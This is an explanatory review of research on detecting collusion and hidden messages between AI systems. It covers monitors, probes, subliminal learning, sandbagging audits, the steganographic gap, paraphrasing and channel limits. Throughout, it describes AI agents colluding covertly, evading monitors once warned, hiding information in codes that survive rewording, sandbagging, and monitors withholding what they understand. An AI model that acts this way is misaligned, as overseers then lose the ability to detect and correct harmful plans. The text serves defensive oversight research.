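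Language-model monitors had a similar problem with timing. Their AUROC was 0.97 when they read the committee's discussion together with the final vote, but 0.67 before the vote. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and could flag nothing before it. The monitors' high scores came largely from seeing the result of the collusion, when it was too late to prevent it.

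A more capable language model would probably not have done much better before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the secret goal in public during the discussion. Mohsin and Rahman also gave a classifier every agent's position in every round, to estimate the best detection possible from positions alone. It caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitors failed mostly because the public positions contained too little evidence, although the agents' wording might still have contained clues that their positions did not.

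In a further test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the agents' parameters and gave them no instruction. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, which seems to conflict with the poor results on uninstructed collusion in NARCBench. But the probes may have detected other traces that the training examples left in the activations, instead of the goal. Nobody had trained the NARCBench agents to collude, so their activations contained no such traces.

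A probe that ranks agents well can still fail to raise an alarm when their behaviour changes. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but fewer of the colluders' scores crossed the alarm threshold that the researchers had already set.

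## Monitors that may not report what they read

Ideally, developers would use a *trusted* monitor, one they have good reason to think would not take part in anything harmful, perhaps because it is too weak to plan it. But a weak monitor may be unable to understand what a more capable model writes. Developers can then use a stronger model that they do not fully trust, such as a copy of the one they are monitoring. Researchers call this *untrusted monitoring*.

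A monitor that is a copy of the sender may understand messages that a different model cannot, because it has the sender's habits of expression and can load the sender's internal vectors without translating them. But if training gave the sender a harmful aim, the copy probably has the same aim. It could then understand a plan for sabotage and not report it.

### Inability and unwillingness

Eve, the trained eavesdropper, can fail only through inability. Training rewards it only for decoding, so it gains nothing by holding back an answer.

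A language model has learned to do many things besides monitoring, and some of them can conflict with reporting. If a monitor understands a share r of the harmful messages it reads and reports a share s of those it understands, it catches r × s of the total. A copy of the sender that understands 90% of the messages and reports half of those catches 45%, while a weaker model that understands only 50% but reports all of those catches 50%.

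More computing time, or a record of the agents' past exchanges, can raise r without changing s. The share s may also vary with the content of the messages. A monitor that shares the sender's aims might report minor rule-breaking but not a serious plan, so its average record could make it look more reliable than it is. A monitor may also withhold information without sharing those aims. GPT-5's guardrails, for example, may have kept it from reporting everything it understood about another model's cipher.

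If a monitor was unwilling to report what it read, its silence is not evidence that the messages were hard to read or that they were harmless. Another AI, or a person, might have understood them at once.

### Traits passed on through clean-looking data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. The effect appeared mainly when the model that produced the data and the model that learned from it had the same origin. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work. The basic experiment has five steps:

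1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. They train a control student on numbers from a model without the trait, then ask both students about their preferences.

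A person checking the filtered data would see only lists of numbers, yet the students often acquired the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect for misaligned behaviour, and when the data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

In the reproduction, each student learned from 10,000 filtered answers. The largest effects were in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma, another open model, and almost absent in a third, Ministral. Some traits moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

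Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple linear probe to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50, and they concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable. But the probe scored one sequence at a time, while a student learns from thousands. If the small lead over chance is real and the probe's scores are normally distributed, averaging the scores of 1,000 independent sequences would raise the figure to about 0.99. A monitor that checks messages one at a time could therefore miss a difference that is easy to detect across the whole collection. Even the averaged score would show only that the collection was unusual, not that it had anything to do with pandas.

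### Why a common origin matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why a shared origin matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount d.

1. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes.
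2. The student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the loss, this changes its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the student's change by d, entry by entry, and add the products. The result is a positive multiple of |Jd|², the squared length of Jd, which cannot be negative.

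So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. The calculation fails if the student starts as a different model, because the student then has a different J and the final result can have either sign. The proof covers one small step and a teacher altered by training. It does not predict how much of a trait a real student will acquire, or fully explain what happens when the teacher's trait comes from an instruction.

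In practice the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on a training method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. They did not find it at all in Llama 3.1, another open model.

Whether a student showed its teacher's trait also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. In one test, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation began with the standard opening used in training, which identified it as Qwen. With no opening, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Developers could miss such a trait in a monitor if they test it under different instructions from those it runs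 with in use.

Other work suggests that a different origin is not a complete safeguard. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed, but describes a later study in which ordinary language carried a trait from one architecture to another. The earlier attempts may have failed because numbers carry traits poorly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions that a trait can also pass through the choice of training data.

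*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested ordinary language, using a teacher model that only paraphrased other text. Two AI judges and a keyword filter removed paraphrases that hinted at the teacher's favourite animal. Two of the five preferences still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one did not pass at all. No human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, so some hints may have remained. The experiment also did not include students from another model family.

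### The same family or a different one

In the subliminal learning experiments, a student acquires a trait by training on a teacher's output. A monitor that only reads messages keeps the same parameters, so the experiments don't show that reading a copy's messages would corrupt it. The danger arises when developers train the monitor on the watched model's output, perhaps to teach it what normal behaviour looks like. If the two models have the same origin, the monitor could acquire an unwanted trait from examples that look harmless. Replacing the monitor with a successor trained on its output might not remove the trait, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait faded only slowly as each student became the next one's teacher.

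A monitor from a different model family is less likely to acquire traits this way, and its developers may have trained it towards different aims. But it is more likely to miss messages that a copy of the sender could read.

Developers can get some of the benefit of a copy without relying on its honesty. They can train one copy on the suspect data and another on comparable clean data, then compare their behavior to measure the suspect data's effect. The results on wolves suggest that the comparison should use several kinds of instructions. Even then, finding no difference would not rule out effects that appear only in untested situations.

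Researchers can also have both a copy of the model that sent the messages and an unrelated model read them. If neither finds anything, that is better evidence that the messages hide nothing than a single monitor's report would be. The unrelated model is less likely to share an aim that would lead it to withhold what it read, and the copy is less likely to lack the context needed to decode the messages. Both could still fail together, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

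### Whether models recognise and favour their own work

A monitor that is a copy of the sender might protect it because it recognises the sender's writing as its own. Models seem to have been bad at this. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were asked whether they had written a given text and which model had. They rarely did better than chance. Giving them a list of the possible models barely helped, so the problem was not just that they didn't know which models to consider. Newer models may be better, so a developer would need to repeat the test on the monitor it plans to use.

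Models may favour whatever they believe to be theirs, even if they cannot recognise it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tasks, models tended to link good qualities with the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. This might be a real preference, or the models might have been playing the role the conversation gave them. Either way, it is a reason not to tell a monitor that it is reading a copy's work, though it is only weak evidence that a monitor would conceal signs of sabotage.

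Poor self-recognition is therefore only slightly reassuring, because a copy can approve a plan without identifying its author. If training gave both models the same harmful aim, the monitor could stay silent because the plan serves that aim, and it would treat an unrelated model's plan the same way.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

An AI that deliberately does worse on a test than it could is *sandbagging*. A monitor that understood a message but claimed it was unreadable would be sandbagging.

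*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. The first team trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. This is a simplified version of sandbagging, because the models had learned a rule and did not have to work out when doing badly would be useful. The team also prepared harmless models likely to attract false accusations.

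To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 questions. The significance test used only the questions where the password changed whether the answer was right. If the password corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5, the model would pass with a gain of 10 points. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 20, the gain would be the same, but the model would fail the significance test because chance often produces a split like that.

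The second team did not have the passwords and could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the harmless models. The models' answers were not sufficient evidence, because sandbaggers could imitate a weaker model's results. Methods that examined the models' internal vectors worked in some cases and did badly in others. Training was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, and even one correct worked example could be enough. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

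For an overseer, recovering a monitor's ability to read messages may matter more than proving that the monitor hid it. If a short period of training on solved examples makes a monitor much better at reading messages, its earlier failure to report their meaning was poor evidence that they were unreadable, whether it had been unwilling or unprepared. The training is less useful against a monitor that withholds only some reports. Such a monitor could show its full ability on the training examples, or on planted test messages, and still not report a real plan.

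### How outside experts weighed one developer's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that is right, the risk could be low even with poor monitoring. Other claims concern whether Anthropic's safeguards, including monitoring of how its staff use the models, would prevent harm.

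The report rates safeguards as "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but "somewhat likely" to do so if it is unknown and pervasive. Untrusted monitoring may be one reason for caution, because a monitor built from a pervasively misaligned model would also be misaligned. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. A favourable review could come from an honest model that judged the argument sound or from a misaligned one trying to get people to accept the argument.

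METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

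They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement about the level of risk is therefore not an endorsement of the monitors, and it gives little reassurance about later models because the main reason for it weakens as capabilities grow.

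Earlier reviews had relied on similar reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities, but warned that "instinctual" misaligned reasoning might go unnoticed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. One reason was that the public had used the model for several weeks without a major incident. This is evidence against misalignment that would have caused a visible incident within weeks, but much weaker evidence that the model was not waiting for a better opportunity. METR's main doubt about Opus 4.6 was that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests less convincing.

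The October 2026 review was fairly brief, and its only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. Five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had announced that it was starting to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the old terms, without that access, so they had to judge the monitoring from Anthropic's own account of it.

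## How to measure what a monitor's silence is worth

When a monitor raises no alarm, an overseer can calculate how much less likely a hidden channel has become. To do this, the overseer needs their earlier estimate of the probability of a hidden channel, the monitor's *catch rate* (how often it raises an alarm when a message has hidden content) and its *false-alarm rate* (how often it raises an alarm when a message has none).

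### Silence as a likelihood ratio

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that two AI systems have a hidden channel, and that if they do, the message the monitor is checking is a hidden one. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it raises no alarm. Out of 1,000 such pairs, 100 would have a channel and 900 would not. The monitor would raise no alarm for 891 of the 900 pairs without one.

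Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of AI systems have a hidden channel, and a monitor is silent about 891 of the 900 pairs without one. If the monitor catches 90% of hidden messages, it is also silent about 10 of the 100 pairs with a channel. Its silence about a pair then lowers the probability that the pair has a channel from 10% to about 1.1% (10 of 901). If the monitor catches only 5%, it is silent about 95 of the 100, and the probability falls only to about 9.6%.

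The *likelihood ratio* gives the same results. It compares how probable silence is with a channel and without one. For a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, it is

(1 − c)/(1 − f)

A monitor's silence multiplies the odds that a hidden channel exists by this ratio, which is about 0.10 for the better monitor and 0.96 for the worse one. If a monitor raises alarms equally often with and without hidden content, the ratio is 1 and its silence is not evidence either way. The final probability also depends on the starting one. An overseer who initially thought a channel was 50% likely would still think it about 9% likely after the better monitor raised no alarm.

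Both catch rates are realistic. Mohsin and Rahman measured how often several monitors caught collusion before the vote in committees of AI agents, with false alarms in 1% of honest runs. The last column applies the calculation to their results, starting from a 10% probability of collusion.

| Monitor | Catch rate | Probability of collusion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given every agent's public position | 5% | 9.6% |
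| Qwen3-14B reading the discussion | 10% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the discussion | 25% | 7.8% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 5.8% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% | 1.5% |

The false-alarm rate depends on which honest agents the testers use. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 19% of ordinary honest agents, so if an agent had a 10% chance of being a colluder, the detector's silence would lower that to about 1.6%. But it also flagged 85% of the agents that had been told to collude and refused. If the honest agents in a real system resembled those refusers, silence would lower the chance only to about 8%.

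### Planted messages

Testers can estimate the monitor's catch rate by planting messages in ordinary traffic. If the monitor flags all 30 planted messages, its true miss rate may still be above zero. A monitor that misses a share m of hidden messages catches 30 in a row with probability (1 − m)³⁰, which is 5% when m is about 9.5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%.

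That is roughly what the 1.1% figure requires. If the monitor misses one of the 30 planted messages, the limit on its miss rate rises to about 15%. It would have to catch about 300 without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a similar number of honest messages. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with 80 honest episodes, a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. They used 1,900 episodes to measure a rate of 1%, which corresponds to 19 false alarms, and 3,894 to measure a rate of 0.1%.

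These estimates assume that real hidden messages resemble the planted ones. Suppose the testers plant only letter ciphers, and the monitor catches every one but cannot detect codes that depend on shared context. If a real channel is equally likely to use either kind of code, the true catch rate is about 50%. Silence then lowers the probability to 5.3%, not 1.1%.

Mohsin and Rahman's results show how large this error can be. The probe that caught 86% of instructed attempts did no better than chance when agents colluded without being told to, in recorded episodes released by Shi and colleagues. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Testers who had planted only instructed collusion would have chosen the wrong monitor.

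Planted messages can also be too easy to find. One classifier separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88 without reading their messages. It used only the number and length of an agent's messages, the agent's place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. When the comparison group was the refusers, its AUROC was only 0.54. Testers can run a similar classifier on their own planted messages, and if it finds them, the monitor may be relying on clues that real hidden messages lack.

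A catch rate can also go out of date. In another of their tests, an alarm caught 87% of collusion attempts. It caught 71% when the researchers warned the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. In the last case, an overseer still using the 87% figure would calculate a 1.4% probability of collusion after silence, when the correct figure was about 4.8%. Most of the loss came from a general fall in the alarm's scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

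Repeated silence from one monitor adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the monitor that catches 5% of hidden messages has now read ten messages without raising an alarm. If its misses were independent, the probability that a channel exists would fall to about 6.9%. But a monitor usually misses a message for a reason, such as being unable to read the code, and that reason applies to all ten. If it catches 5% because it can read one code in 20, and each pair of systems sticks to one code, the probability stays at about 9.5%.

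### The steganographic gap

With planted messages, testers learn whether a monitor catches the codes they thought of. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues can reveal a code that nobody has deciphered, because it measures who benefits from a message. The calculation has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it, such as accuracy in saying how a tossed coin ended up.
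2. The *receiver*, the system suspected of knowing the code, does the task with the message and without it. The improvement, I_rec, is the information that the receiver can use.
3. A trusted *sentinel*, a model of similar ability that does not know the code, does the same. Its improvement is I_sen.
4. The gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is 0 if the sentinel gains as much as the receiver and 1 if it gains nothing.

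The scores in the experiment with codewords for coin flips were normalised gaps. The model with four codewords gained 52 percentage points of accuracy from its own written reasoning, and a sentinel that knew two of them gained 37 from the same reasoning, so the gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For a model with two codewords and a sentinel that knew neither, the gap was 0.70. Both sentinels lacked two codewords, so an auditor can't predict the gap by counting unknown words and has to measure what each sentinel can do.

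Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the gap grows as a message becomes harder to read. They had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, write out its reasoning on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and coin flips. They then encoded a growing share of the words with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and gave the text to a sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encoded to 1 when all were. In the experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher, the gap grew as the researchers increased the number of training examples from 2,000 to 6,000.

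The choice of sentinel can distort the result. With Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, as the sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher. The small model did badly without the reasoning and so had more to gain from it. A sentinel that is too weak to follow the reasoning can produce the opposite error, a positive gap when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels, because a gap that remains with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

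The choice of task matters just as much. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use the numbers in an encoded solution, and the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero. The researchers had also added remarks to some texts that made the model appear to notice it was being tested. The gap for detecting those remarks rose steeply with the share of words in cipher. An auditor who tested only answer prediction would have missed this hidden content.

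A message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its summaries. The "correct" decisions in the training data depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality. It learned to use a negative tone for one group and a positive tone for the other. An untrained copy of the model could use the tone to predict the decision as well as the trained model could, about 88% of the time, so there was no gap despite the discrimination.

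Some hidden messages produce no gap in the test even though the receiver can use them elsewhere. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a yes-or-no answer, and both can see a status light that is equally likely to be on or off. Alice reverses the answer if the light is on, then encrypts the result with a key that Bob has. Bob can see the light, so he recovers the answer every time. If the auditor replays the message without showing him the light, he can still decrypt it but learns nothing about the answer, so the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues prove that a case like this exists no matter how much context the auditor includes.

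The test also misses information that the receiver saves for later, and a receiver could close the gap by sandbagging. But unlike measures of message size, the gap reflects how much the hidden content improves the decision, so a single bit can produce a large gap if the decision depends on it.

### Rewording the message

Testers can also look for a code by rewording messages, as in the experiments on market agents and written reasoning. Anthropic used a version of this test on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anwar and colleagues. In this version, testers paraphrase the trained model's written reasoning, then train one copy of the original model on the paraphrases and another on the unaltered text. If both copies do equally well, the exact wording apparently did not matter.

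This conclusion holds only if the paraphrase removes any code. Anwar and colleagues tested that assumption by training models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways. A model that could read the code made the right decision every time, while one that relied on the applicant's finances was right about 70% of the time. The researchers then had one model reword the summaries lightly, and a version of it with stronger instructions reword them heavily.

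| What carried the code | Accuracy after light rewording | Accuracy after heavy rewording | Steganographic gap before rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
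| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

Light rewording removed only one of the six codes. Neither version of the rewording removed the last two, because those codes were part of the meaning a paraphrase is supposed to keep. If the receiver does as well after rewording as before, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived.

A fall in performance after rewording is also ambiguous. A model compared samples of the heavily reworded summaries with the originals and flagged about 16% as having lost or changed important content. One turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries with no code, heavy rewording cut the accuracy of correct rejections from 67% to 59%, so a model could do worse after rewording even if it had never used a code.

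The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but its size was not always reliable. For the headings, the sentinel scored only 48% because it was not used to the style of the summaries. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, it scored 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35. The researchers planted these codes deliberately, and codes that develop during ordinary training may be noisier and easier for a paraphrase to disrupt.

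Developers can use paraphrasing as a safeguard as well as a test. If a second model rewords the reasoning throughout training, a model that drifts into a private language will lose information and perform worse, which discourages the drift. But *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that the model being trained might learn a code that survives the paraphraser. It suggests using one paraphraser during training and a very different one after training, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will not survive the second.

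### Patterns across groups of agents

Collusion can also show in the combined behaviour of several agents when no single message looks unusual. Rose and colleagues take a probe score from every agent and estimate how much more probable all the scores together would be if some subgroup were colluding than if none were. n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten. A detector can use the subgroup that best fits the scores or average over all subgroups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every subgroup size and signal strength, and none of the methods they tried was best on every task.

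An overseer who monitors agents continuously can keep a running product, starting at 1 and multiplying after each round by the likelihood ratio for that round's scores. If nobody is colluding, the average value of the product stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts. Since the product cannot be negative, a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If the scores in every round are twice as probable under collusion as without it, the product passes 100 in the seventh round.

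The total also helps an overseer interpret silence. While it is near 1, the scores fit collusion and innocence about equally well, so the lack of an alarm is little evidence of innocence. If the overseer clears a group only when its total falls to 0.05, at most 5% of colluding groups will pass. This guarantee depends on knowing what colluders' scores look like, and Rose and colleagues warn that the strict guarantees no longer hold if the detector uses the best-fitting subgroup.

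Detectors can rely only on what agents do, without using their messages or activations. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They calculated each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have gained by changing only its own action, and subtracted the average regret of two suspected colluders from that of the other agents. If the difference is positive, the pair did better for themselves than the others did.

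The researchers tried this with 19 models, giving two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19. A language model that read the messages raised its collusion score by at least one point on a five-point scale for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts were 15 of the 19. The 11 uninstructed cases are weak evidence of collusion, because random variation alone would make the advantage rise in about half the models. The agents' actions and messages often did not match, and some agents wrote plans to collude but did not carry them out.

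A detector based on regret needs an explicit goal for the whole group, a list of the suspected colluders, and actions whose effects show quickly. It could miss a plan that leaves the group's results unchanged. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more room to talk.

Statistical detection has a limit that no better method can remove. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, derives it for any monitor that sees only what agents send and do. If ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the agents' behaviour without a hidden channel and with one, then

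catch rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

With a divergence of 0.005 nats and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor can catch at most 6% of cases. Even at that limit, its silence would lower a 10% probability of collusion only to about 9.5%. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, it can catch at most 3.5% of cases.

More messages raise the limit because the divergences of independent messages add up. For example, 100 messages with a divergence of 0.005 nats each total 0.5 nats. The formula then allows a catch rate of up to 51%, although it does not guarantee that any monitor will reach it. Ghanem points out that if a monitor starts afresh with every session, colluders can exploit this by spreading a message over several sessions. A monitor that keeps records for each agent across sessions can combine the weak evidence from each session,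 but it takes longer to raise an alarm.

### Limits on the channel

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by restricting what the systems can send. If each message must be one of four approved sentences, it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to any decoder, even a receiver with a key.

The restriction also limits what the receiver can guess. One message with four possible values can make a correct guess at most four times as likely. If the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely plans, the receiver's chance of naming it rises from 0.1% to at most 0.4%. But five messages have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations, which is enough to identify the plan. Sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 64 messages.

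AI systems may need to send only two bits to coordinate a harmful plan. Ghanem gives the example of competing companies' agents that secretly agree who should win each round of an auction. With four bidders, one approved sentence would be enough to identify the winner. A limit on the channel can prevent the systems from sending long instructions, but not from signaling each other to carry out instructions they already have.

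The overseer must count everything the sender can vary. If the sender may also stay silent, there are five options and the limit is 2.3 bits. If it can choose any of 60 seconds in which to send one of the four sentences, there are 240 options and the limit is 7.9 bits. Releasing messages at fixed times removes the choice of second. For agents that use software tools, Ghanem notes that accepting only structured inputs, removing extra spaces and putting every input in a standard form leave less room for a hidden message than accepting free text.

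These restrictions also limit useful communication. An agent needs about 10 bits to name one of 1,000 spare parts, so it would have to send five of the two-bit messages. The same five messages could name one of 1,000 secret plans. The conflict between blocking hidden messages and allowing useful ones is smaller when the task has only one correct message and the overseer can check it. If the overseer knows which part is broken, they will notice if the agent orders a different one to send a signal. An agent that is brainstorming or negotiating has many acceptable things to say, and every free choice between them can carry hidden information.

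### When a failure to decode counts

A failure to decode is good evidence that the systems sent nothing harmful if all the conditions below hold. If any of them fails, the overseer should use a lower catch rate in the calculation, perhaps one close to the false-alarm rate.

- The code did not adapt to this monitor. Nobody used the monitor's verdicts to train the systems, and the systems had no chance to practise against it.
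- Fresh attackers of several kinds also failed, after the code had stopped changing. Those attackers could read planted messages in comparable codes, so their failure doesn't just mean that the code was too strong for all of them.
- Testers measured the catch rate with planted messages that resemble the real ones, and the false-alarm rate on the kind of honest messages the monitor will meet. They repeated both measurements when the systems, the task or the monitor changed.
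- The monitor had the context that the receiver had, including past exchanges, related conversations and anything else that could change what a message means.
- The monitor had reason to report what it read. If it could share the sender's aims, a capable reader of a different origin also checked the messages.
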